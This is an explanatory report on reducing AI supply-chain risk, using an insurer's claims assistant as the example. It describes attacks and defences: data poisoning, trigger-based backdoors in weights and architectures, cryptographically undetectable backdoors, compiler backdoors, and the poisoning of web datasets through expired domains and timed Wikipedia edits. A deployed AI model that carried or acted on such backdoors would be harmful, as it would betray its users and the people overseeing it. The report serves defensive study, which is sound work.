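# Reducing AI supply-chain risk: layered defences, in-house development and re-training public models on private data

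## What an AI system is built from, and how its parts can be compromised

The AI supply chain consists of the data, trained models, software, hardware and services in an AI system that come from someone else. Very few organisations make all of these themselves. A hospital or bank using a language model usually gets the model from one company, the software around it from many firms and volunteers, and the computing power from a cloud provider. Any of these parts can be faulty, and attackers tamper with some of them before they reach the customer.

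Advice on reducing AI supply-chain risk often includes the same six measures. An organisation can layer several different safeguards, design and train its models in-house, take data only from trusted sources, profile each dataset before training on it, keep its software up to date, and re-train a public model on its own private data. Government agencies firmly support some of these measures and barely support others. The reasons are easier to follow with an example system.

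### The parts of one system

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant to help its staff handle claims. Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. The insurer has 20,000 private records of about 1,000 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. It could train its own model from scratch, download a public model with 8 billion parameters and continue training it on these records, or buy the assistant as a service and send its claims to another company's computers.

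The chain starts with data on every route. A language model learns general language from far more text than an insurer owns. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry paper, puts the usual amount at petabytes. It describes how developers mix sources in fixed proportions, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Anyone can post on a forum, so a stranger can write a little of the training data without breaking into anything. Contractors often label the examples, which puts another company between the insurer and the source of its model's training data.

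Training turns the data into a model. The developer first chooses an architecture, the arrangement of layers that text passes through. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those layers until the outputs fit the examples better. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and developers distribute them as a file. A file of 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. A base model is a general-purpose trained model that others adapt to their own task. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its developer has released the training data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. When people talk about re-training a public model on private data, they nearly always mean fine-tuning. The insurer would fine-tune the downloaded model on its 20,000 records.

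Developers write models in software frameworks such as PyTorch, which need other packages, which need others in turn. A dependency is a package that a project needs but someone else maintains. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning each dependency to an exact version, so that it changes only on purpose, and checking its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a swapped package won't match the expected one.

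The software runs on processors, which have their own drivers and firmware. Attackers have reached this layer too. In 2018, malware hit the chip maker TSMC through an outside IT provider's software updates, one of several incidents described in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British company Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at Oxford.

The supply chain also includes services, such as cloud hosting, data labelling or the complete assistant. If the insurer buys the complete assistant, it still depends on the data, weights and packages but can no longer inspect them. In the workshop behind the Oxford study, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The accompanying survey had 18 respondents, so this is about 14 people, and people who attend a workshop on the subject probably pay it more attention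 than most.

The usual remedy for not knowing what is in a system is a software bill of materials, or SBOM, which lists a program's components and how they depend on each other. The current official advice for ordinary software is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the American cyber security agency, issued in July with partners from many countries. For AI systems, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on further, voluntary entries, including the hash of each model file and the model's lineage, including any earlier model it was fine-tuned from. Such a record of where a component came from and what people did to it is called its provenance. An SBOM would let the insurer quickly find out whether it uses a component that has just been reported as compromised, but not whether an unreported component is safe.

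### Code, learned behaviour and lost secrets

An attacker who gets hold of one of these parts can run hostile code, make the model behave harmfully, or steal secrets. A defence against one of these attacks often does nothing to stop the others.

Hostile code is the most familiar kind of compromise. It runs when somebody installs a package or loads a file, and it can do whatever that person's account can do. In December 2022 attackers uploaded a package named torchtriton to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. The package imitated the name of a genuine PyTorch component and stole data from the computers of people who installed it. Compromised releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, also contained hostile code. Model files can contain it too, because some formats store instructions with the weights, and the computer runs them when it loads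 the file.

A model's weights can make it behave maliciously on certain inputs without containing any malicious code. A malware scanner won't detect this, because the weIghts file holds only numbers. One way to cause such behaviour is data poisoning, which means planting or altering training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. An attacker can also fine-tune a sound open-weight model on poisoned data and publish the result under a plausible name.

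A system can leak secrets or private data even when it works perfectly. By querying a model, attackers can sometimes extract pieces of its training data or work out whether that data included a particular record. They can also break into a supplier that stores the customer's data. For an insurer, this is the harm that falls on policyholders, because their claims are in the records.

A single incident can combine these kinds of compromise. Torchtriton was hostile code that stole secrets. The Coalition for Secure AI also points out that a compromised Python package could silently modify training data, in which case the hostile code would change what the model learns. The insurer would then have to catch the package before training starts, because deleting it afterwards would not fix the model.

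### A backdoor that produces gibberish

The learned behaviour that worries defenders most is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a pattern or some other condition. Researchers often study backdoors that produce only nonsense text, which is harmless. For example, if the trigger were the invented word "quillomar", the assistant would give the insurer's staff a good summary of a claim, but return gibberish if the same claim contained that word.

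The attack success rate is the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the insurer put the trigger word into 200 claims and got gibberish for 190 of them, the rate would be 95%. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists a high rate as one of four standards for a robust backdoor. The rate covers only claims with the trigger word, so testers have to count failures on ordinary claims separately. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs that count to be close to zero.

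In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data from which their models first learned language. They then put the models through alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. With the trigger present, the models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. The researchers counted text as gibberish if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is, exceeded 100. Without the trigger, they could not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. An insurer could therefore test a poisoned assistant on ten thousand ordinary claims and find nothing wrong, because none of them would contain the trigger.

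A larger training dataset may not dilute the effect of a few poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, in which the larger models got proportionally more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked reliably with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so about 22 times as much text gave no protection. This backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is simple to teach, and 250 documents may not be enough for subtler behaviour. Still, a defender should focus more on how many documents an attacker could plant than on what percentage of the data they would make up. The insurer also cannot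 safely assume that its own fine-tuning would remove a backdoor, because this one could survive alignment.

### Where official advice stands

The main official document on AI supply-chain risk comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The agency published it on 16 October 2025 and reissued it on 5 March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document covers data, models, software, hardware and services, giving the risks of each and then the mitigations. Where possible, it maps the risks to the catalogue of attacks that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Adversarial Machine Learning* for NIST, the American standards institute. The list of changes in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine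 learning* (2026) gives the main additions as advice on revising risk management, quarantining outside data and testing how models perform.

The first edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The 2026 revision changes this to "several organisations". The vaguer wording is better because organisations cannot report poisoning in a survey if they have not discovered it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

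The agencies close by telling organisations to combine their mitigations in a defence-in-depth strategy, which uses several different safeguards so that protection does not depend on any single one. For diversity, they suggest using an ensemble, which means training several models, or training on several datasets, for the same task and comparing the results. A compromised component should then stand out, because combinations that include it give different answers from the rest. In 2026 the agencies added that ensembles are relatively complex, need more resources and may not be practical for lower-risk situations, whereas the first edition mentioned no drawbacks.

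The joint text of 2026 does not recommend in-house development. It mentions it only once, when describing its intended readers, who range from organisations that build everything themselves to those that supply the training data and outsource the rest. If anything, the guidance has moved away from in-house development since 2025, when the directorate warned that open-source models and public datasets could make supply-chain risks "more pronounced". The 2026 text calls pre-trained models and third-party datasets beneficial, though they may already be compromised. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre say that building internally may give an organisation more oversight of the data pipeline and the model's logic. An insurer that trained its own model would still use other people's frameworks and processors, and probably other people's text.

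The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe avoiding unknown suppliers as simple and effective. In their section on models, they add that this does not eliminate all risk and that organisations should treat everything from the web as untrusted. Even a trusted supplier can pass on a compromised file. Checking a hash proves that the insurer received what the supplier published, but it cannot reveal a change made before publication.

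The guidance describes dataset profiling (examining a dataset's contents and statistics before training) under other names. The agencies want organisations to review data for obvious errors and filter out noise, outliers and poisoned content. Since March 2026, they have also wanted organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems until it passes automated tests. They say that preventing data risks often works better than detecting them. Because developers may not spot poisoned data, ETSI says they should at least record the address of each page they collect and when they collected it, so that they can check whether the page is in their data if someone reports an attack.

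In 2025 the directorate asked for an SBOM and an audit of components so that known weaknesses would be addressed. The 2026 second edition, in NCSC-NZ's copy of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, adds that organisations should plan to keep software and dependencies up to date with security patches. Prompt updates fix known vulnerabilities, but they could also bring a compromised release into the insurer's systems. In one of the agencies' own case studies, an attacker compromised a published AI library in 2024, and people who installed the package also got cryptocurrency-mining malware.

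The agencies discuss re-training on private data only indirectly. Under "model refining" they group fine-tuning with compression and pruning, which removes some of the weights. These methods alter a model enough to disrupt malware hidden in pieces among its weights, but they often reduce its performance. The agencies say only that such methods can help against "some" poisoning, and this claim covers fine-tuning in general, not fine-tuning on private data specifically. They also give fine-tuning as a reason to test a model more often, because its behaviour may drift. Private training data could also be exposed, a risk the agencies would reduce by removing whatever the model does not need and anonymising the rest where possible.

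They do not rank these measures or estimate how much risk each one removes. In March 2026 they added a sentence that lets organisations set priorities based on their own risk assessments. ETSI is stricter in places. An operator that adopts a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put other controls in place, and anyone who intends to use a released model must rerun its evaluations. But ETSI also refers operators to cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls.

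## Deciding what to develop in-house

An organisation that says it built a model in-house may mean that its engineers wrote the architecture and training code, that they trained the model from random starting weights, or that they collected the data. These are separate decisions. The insurer could train from random weights with an architecture file copied from a stranger, or write all the code itself but train on web pages that anyone can edit.

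| What the organisation does itself | Harms this removes | Harms that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Writes or reviews the architecture and training code | Hidden logic in a copied model definition or training script, if reviewers notice it | Backdoors in downloaded weights; poisoned data; hostile code in frameworks, compilers and drivers |
| Trains from random starting weights | Backdoors that an earlier trainer left in the weights; hostile code inside a downloaded model file | Backdoors in the architecture; poisoned data; tampering with random numbers, compiled models or stored files |
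| Collects the data | Tampering by data vendors and labelling contractors | Text that outsiders wrote into the material; tampering by staff; leaks of private records through the finished model |

Even the insurer's private records contain text written by outsiders, because claimants write part of every claim, so a fraudster who files claims is already contributing to the training data.

### Backdoors in the architecture

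Most known backdoors are in a model's weights, so discarding the weights removes them. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that this fails when the attacker has changed the architecture. They gave an image classifier an extra connection from the input image to a layer near the output. Fixed arithmetic on this connection produced roughly zero for ordinary images and a very large number for images with a small checkerboard in one corner. The large number overrode the rest of the network's computation. The arithmetic used no learned weights, so later training did not remove the backdoor.

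The researchers first trained the classifier on small pictures of animals and vehicles. Then, acting as the defender, they replaced every weight with a random number and retrained the network on photographs of celebrities. This completely removed two ordinary backdoors, which they had put in the weights of other copies for comparison, but the architectural backdoor survived. Adding the checkerboard cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing, and in one set of examples the model identified every face as Will Smith.

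This attack was crude, though, because the attacker could make the classifier fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. It also needed a path from input to output that bypassed all learned weights, which a reviewer can look for. When the researchers instead let a search algorithm design backdoored architectures, fine-tuning undid almost all of the backdoors within a few passes over the data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, mentions another kind that is hidden in a network's basic operations and also survived full re-training. According to the survey, no mainstream benchmark labels such structures, which makes it hard to measure how well a detector finds them.

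More recent attacks on language models can also steal data or control the model's answers. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) altered a model so that a request containing a trigger could copy or overwrite another user's answer from the same batch. With such a model, one of the insurer's customers could read a reply about somebody else's claim. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) added a little code to models that take both images and text. The code pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction when a trigger word appears. One model then refused to answer in 100% of triggered tests, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs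 stayed the same.

Both of these newer attacks use numbers computed from the trained weights, such as the direction that represents refusal. Re-training from random weights would change what those numbers represent and probably disable the attacks in their present form. The direct evidence that an architectural backdoor can survive complete re-training comes mainly from image classifiers.

Reading the code is a weak defence against backdoors. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 practitioners, ten of them PhD students, a clean and a backdoored version of each of two model files and 15 minutes to say which version they preferred. The backdoor made up 1 to 1.5% of each backdoored file. Nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version (8 of 14 for one model, 10 of 14 for the other). The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more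 minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors. Professional auditors with a week might do much better, but they would also have to find the right file in a whole repository, whereas these participants were given it.

Automated checks work better on narrow questions. Küchler and colleagues wrote a tool that traces how information flows through a model and can prove that one user's input never affects another user's output. They ran it on models from Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, and found over 200 that accidentally lacked this separation because of how they round numbers to save memory. Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that looks for unusual changes in a model's internal state from layer to layer. In one test it caught all 500 triggered prompts but also flagged 2.6% of ordinary ones. At that rate, an insurer processing 1,000 claims a day would get about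 26 false alarms daily. On a second task it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and flagged nearly 10% of ordinary ones.

Avoiding unfamiliar architectures altogether takes less work. The insurer can load downloaded weights into a major library's standard implementation and refuse any model that needs its own code. The insurer then relies on the library's maintainers, but so do many other users, who might notice a change to its code.

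### The limits of inspecting someone else's model

Suppose the insurer pays another company to train a fraud classifier and then inspects the result. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some settings no practical inspection can reveal whether the trainer left a backdoor. The trainer keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can flip the classifier's decision on any claim by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of an amount. A tester without the key can do only negligibly better than random guessing at telling whether a model is backdoored.

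If the tester can only submit claims and read the answers, the trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Claims with a valid signature get whatever decision the trainer wants. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one claim on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). Someone who read the weights might still notice the signature check, because the researchers did not try to hide it there.

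A stronger theorem covers testers who have the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which has one hidden layer. The weights in that layer are random and never change, and training adjusts only the output layer. For an input x, the network computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and training chooses the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Because of that pattern, adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Every term changes sign, and so does the decision. Revealing the random numbers afterwards does not help the tester. Telling them from honest ones is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, a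 problem on which cryptographers base some modern encryption. A similar theorem, for one-hidden-layer networks of the common ReLU type, rests on the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

These are assumptions, and AI systems have recently found new attacks on related problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reviews one set of results. Anthropic had found a faster quantum attack on certain structured lattices but no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured ones, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. The 2022 theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, so its assumption looks at least as sound as before. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some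 of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said these do not affect the American post-quantum standards, several of which use lattices. For planted clique, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that nobody knows an efficient algorithm when the hidden group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

A bigger limitation is that these networks are far simpler than a language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner little advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well. The paper's own construction works in deep networks, and even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect it, apart from a small statistical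 error. But it needs a fixed random first layer and limits on how sharply the later layers respond to changes.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, came closer to a practical attack. They planted backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, and the attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time on one standard dataset. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer with a reliable baseline might notice. Their proof also compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model with added random noise, not with a freshly trained model. Constructions for language models exist, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical.

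An inspection that finds no backdoor cannot prove that a model has none, and in the settings the theorems cover, a better scanner would not change that. None of this shows that any particular downloaded language model has an undetectable backdoor.

In-house training improves the insurer's position because an outside attacker no longer controls the random numbers or the weights and may be able to reach only the data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have cryptographic protection. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion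 parameters were consistent with this result.

However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an insurer that suspects nothing will not have. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the training texts themselves to a secret key. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) argues that every trained network contains internal directions that an attacker can exploit without planting anything. If that is right, in-house training would not remove these directions, though keeping the weights private should make them harder to find.

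### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes backdoors without detecting them, and compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. The paper illustrates the method with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats this with new random values of u and takes the most common result, the chance of error soon becomes tiny.

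The same idea can protect a user from a backdoored model. The defender queries the model on several random inputs that each look ordinary, rather than on the suspicious input itself, and combines the answers. An attacker cannot corrupt the answers to many ordinary inputs without lowering the model's measured accuracy. The defender does not need the weights and assumes nothing about the model that testing cannot verify.

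The method requires some knowledge about the correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works where the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. An insurer might be able to use it on a bought-in model that estimates repair costs from a few measurements, if the true relationship is nearly linear. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good summary of a claim, so these theorems don't cover the insurer's assistant.

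Fine-tuning is a less principled way to remove a backdoor without finding it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A buyer could notice that training had no effect, but the result means there is no general guarantee that a little further training will remove a backdoor.

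### What in-house training still inherits

Training a model in-house does not remove the risks from outside software, hardware and web data. The Coalition for Secure AI lists several of these risks, including flaws in a framework's optimisation routines, which could stop the model's weights from updating properly, and compromised code in the ready-made binaries that drive accelerator chips.

Compilers are easier to overlook. Before a model goes into service, a compiler often translates it into fast instructions for a particular chip, which introduces tiny numerical differences. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes specially prepared models that behaved normally before compilation but had a working backdoor afterwards. In experiments on six models and three compilers, the attack success rate was 100%. The insurer's own model would not contain this kind of backdoor unless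 someone had prepared it, but the researchers also recovered natural triggers from 31 of the 100 real-world models they examined. The insurer should therefore test the compiled model, which is the version its staff will use.

Training on rented hardware reintroduces an outside party, the hardware provider. The undetectable backdoors for random-feature networks required control of only the random numbers, so an organisation that trains in the cloud should choose its own random seed. In principle, it could also demand a mathematical proof that the provider ran the agreed training program, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

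In-house development also gives more power to the organisation's own staff. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It rejected reports of huge losses as exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The incident was sabotage rather than a backdoor, but it shows that a junior employee with ordinary access can disrupt training at a large AI company. A small in-house team may be more exposed, because one person often has write access to the data, the code and the finished weights.

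The Coalition for Secure AI says storage is a common route for insider attacks. It recommends strict access controls, logs that reveal tampering, and a cryptographic signature on every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which the team verifies before training continues. Outside suppliers also have insiders, and a customer cannot vet those people or read the suppliers' logs.

### What training from scratch costs

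A rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to compute the output and four to work out how the weights should change. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, would need 500,000 hours to train the model. A thousand such GPUs would finish in three weeks. Fine-tuning the same model on three passes over the insurer's 20 million tokens, a total of 60 million, would take one GPU two hours.

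GPU rental prices depend on the chip, the contract and the month. The costs below assume $3 per GPU-hour. At $2 the large run would cost $1 million, and at $4 it would cost $2 million.

| Training job | Tokens processed | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model from scratch | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Fine-tuning that model, three passes | 60 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | $6 |
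| 100-million-parameter classifier from scratch, ten passes | 200 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 0.1 | under $1 |

The $1.5 million covers one successful run, but not failed runs, smaller preliminary experiments, storage or the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Staff may well cost more than computing, since ten engineers at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would add $3 million a year. Fine-tuning also costs far more than $6 once the work of preparing the records and testing the result is included, but a small team can do it in weeks.

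Training from scratch on fifteen trillion tokens would also take 750,000 times as much text as the insurer owns, so nearly all of it would have to come from the web or from data vendors. The insurer would then be responsible for filtering that text, a job the developer of a public base model has already done, well or badly. If somebody discovered poisoned documents after training, the insurer might have to pay for the whole run again.

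An in-house assistant would probably also be worse than a leading model, whose developer can spend far more on data, computing and later training than the insurer could. A weak assistant makes more mistakes on ordinary claims, which may do more harm than the backdoor it was meant to avoid. Staff may also give up on it and paste claims into a public chatbot, sending private data to the kind of outside company the insurer wanted to keep it from.

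### Small models and fully open models

Many tasks do not need a general language model. If the insurer only wants to sort claims into twenty categories, it can train a small classifier from random weights on its own labelled records. The computing costs almost nothing, and the team can repeat the training whenever it doubts the data. A classifier that can only output one of twenty labels cannot write out a policyholder's record or follow instructions hidden in a claim. It can still learn a backdoor from poisoned claims, and it will handle unusual wording less well than a model trained on much of the web. Somebody also has to label the examples.

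For tasks that need fluent language, a fully open model offers some of the transparency of in-house training without most of the cost. Its developer publishes the weights, the training code, and either the data or instructions for rebuilding it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released one such model, Olmo 3, in November 2025, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released another, Apertus, in September 2025, with 8 and 70 billion. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the smaller version matches the calculation above, and the insurer can download it for free.

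Published data lets a user check whether a web page reported as poisoned was in the training set. With only the weights, a user has to ask the developer. But publishing the data does not mean anyone has read it, and 250 poisoned documents, enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments described earlier, would be very hard to spot among trillions of tokens.

It also does not prove that the published code and data produced the published weights. Repeating the full run would cost $1.5 million and would mostly settle that question. If a developer also publishes checkpoints saved during training, an auditor can restart from one and check whether training leads to the next. Repeating 1% of the run for the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 5,000 GPU-hours and cost $15,000. Small differences in GPU arithmetic usually prevent an exact match, so the auditor could miss a subtle change, as well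 as any change in the other 99% of the run.

### Choosing what to build

The choice should start from the task. If a fixed set of answers is enough, a small model trained from scratch is cheap and removes the risk from inherited weights. If staff need summaries and free-form answers, starting from a public base model makes more sense for nearly every organisation. Training a general model from scratch is worth considering only if the organisation has a realistic reason to fear that someone has tampered with every suitable public model, has millions of dollars to spend, and can filter trillions of tokens at least as well as existing developers do. A defence ministry might meet all three conditions, especially if it shares the cost with allies, but an insurer will not.

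If the organisation has to account for a public model's training data to a regulator, it should favour a fully open model and accept some loss of capability. If it mainly needs to keep claims off other companies' computers, any open-weight model that runs on its own hardware will do. If it buys the complete assistant instead, it should make sure that it can change vendors later. In the workshop survey by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% of organisations had already changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

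On every route that involves running a model, the organisation should do some work in-house: use a standard architecture, choose its own random seeds for any training, sign its checkpoints and require a second person to approve changes to data or weights. This would take the insurer a few weeks of an engineer's time. The insurer would also save money by not training from scratch, and could spend it on testing the model it adopts.

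## Choosing data sources and checking what was received

Some of the data the insurer uses to train or fine-tune models will come from outside. Suppose it wants to buy 10,000 sample claims with expert summaries from a data vendor and add them to its own 20,000 records. Insurance Business' *ASD flags AI supply chain risks for Australian businesses* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use trusted sources and to verify data with digital signatures or checksums, such as hashes.

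Trusting a data source involves three separate questions: whether the supplier is the company it claims to be (identity), whether anyone has changed the data since that company published it (integrity), and whether the data was fit to train on when it was published (soundness). Signatures and checksums help with identity and integrity, but not with soundness, so they don't reveal whether an attacker poisoned the data before publication.

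### What signatures, hashes and records can prove

A careful vendor computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. The insurer should get the matching public key from somewhere other than the download page, such as the contract, because an attacker who controls the page could replace the key along with the data. The insurer uses the public key to check that somebody with the vendor's secret key signed the manifest. It then recomputes the hash of every file it received and compares the results with the manifest.

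Unsigned hashes give much weaker protection than signed ones, because an intruder who can replace the data on a website can usually replace the hashes next to it. A valid signature doesn't show that the data is authentic if someone has stolen the signing key.

The insurer should also keep a fixed snapshot, an exact, read-only copy of the files it trained on. If the vendor later reports a problem with one batch, the insurer can check whether it used that batch and retrain without it. A provenance record also helps if it lists who wrote, labelled and later edited each example. Without that record, the insurer might have to throw away all 10,000 claims because of one dishonest contractor.

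Now suppose this contractor planted 100 poisoned summaries before the vendor computed any hashes. The signature is valid and every hash matches. The snapshot preserves the poisoned summaries, and the provenance record correctly names the contractor. These checks can only compare the data with an earlier copy, which was already poisoned. To find the poisoned summaries, somebody has to examine the content itself, for example by profiling the dataset.

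### Web data can change after somebody checks it

Publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing hundreds of terabytes of images is expensive and copying them raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user then downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years later.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that strangers could exploit this delay. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired name can serve any picture from the addresses on the list that use it. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions, would have cost $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because its makers had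 taken nearly a year to collect the list and some domains had already expired.

The researchers bought a few expired domains to see who was still downloading images from them, and returned an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They tested the attack only on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They couldn't change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack, and found none.

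Downloading a finished snapshot avoids the expired domains, but an attacker can time edits to be included in it. Wikipedia published snapshots on a predictable schedule, so a vandal could edit an article shortly before the snapshot reached it. Even if editors undid the change within hours, it would stay in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as edit limits and account bans. For 35 other languages, the median was 8.2%. They proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. By their estimate, 50% of the vandalism that editors eventually catch is undone within five minutes, and 90% within a day.

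After the warning about expired domains, the maintainers of six datasets quickly began to publish a hash of each image, and the researchers gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. However, a strict check would discard 62% of the images still online in one dataset from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures.

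Published hashes also help only if the downloader checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. LAION-5B, a larger dataset related to LAION-400M, at first had hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the pictures, so a swapped picture would have passed the check. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The insurer can avoid most of these problems by choosing datasets that come as complete files.

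In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) concluded that it is feasible to poison training data by posting in public discussion boxes on other people's web pages, without buying a domain or editing an encyclopedia. They also developed a way to estimate whether planted text survives the crawling and filtering that developers do before training, a question earlier studies had largely ignored. An insurer that downloads a base model cannot repeat this filtering, but it can ask the developer whether the data included comment sections.

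### How much poisoned data is enough

A buyer might accept a dataset if the supplier promises that no more than 0.1% of it is bad. That would allow 20 bad records in a dataset of 20,000 but 1,000 in a dataset of a million, and 1,000 may well be enough for a backdoor. In the pre-training experiments described earlier, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested. Together they contained 420,000 tokens, about as much text as three or four novels.

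The same paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also found this pattern in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service.

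A likely reason is that the clean examples don't contain the trigger. Each poisoned example strengthens the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour, while a clean claim about a broken windscreen does almost nothing to weaken it. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the attack. In another of their tests, though, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

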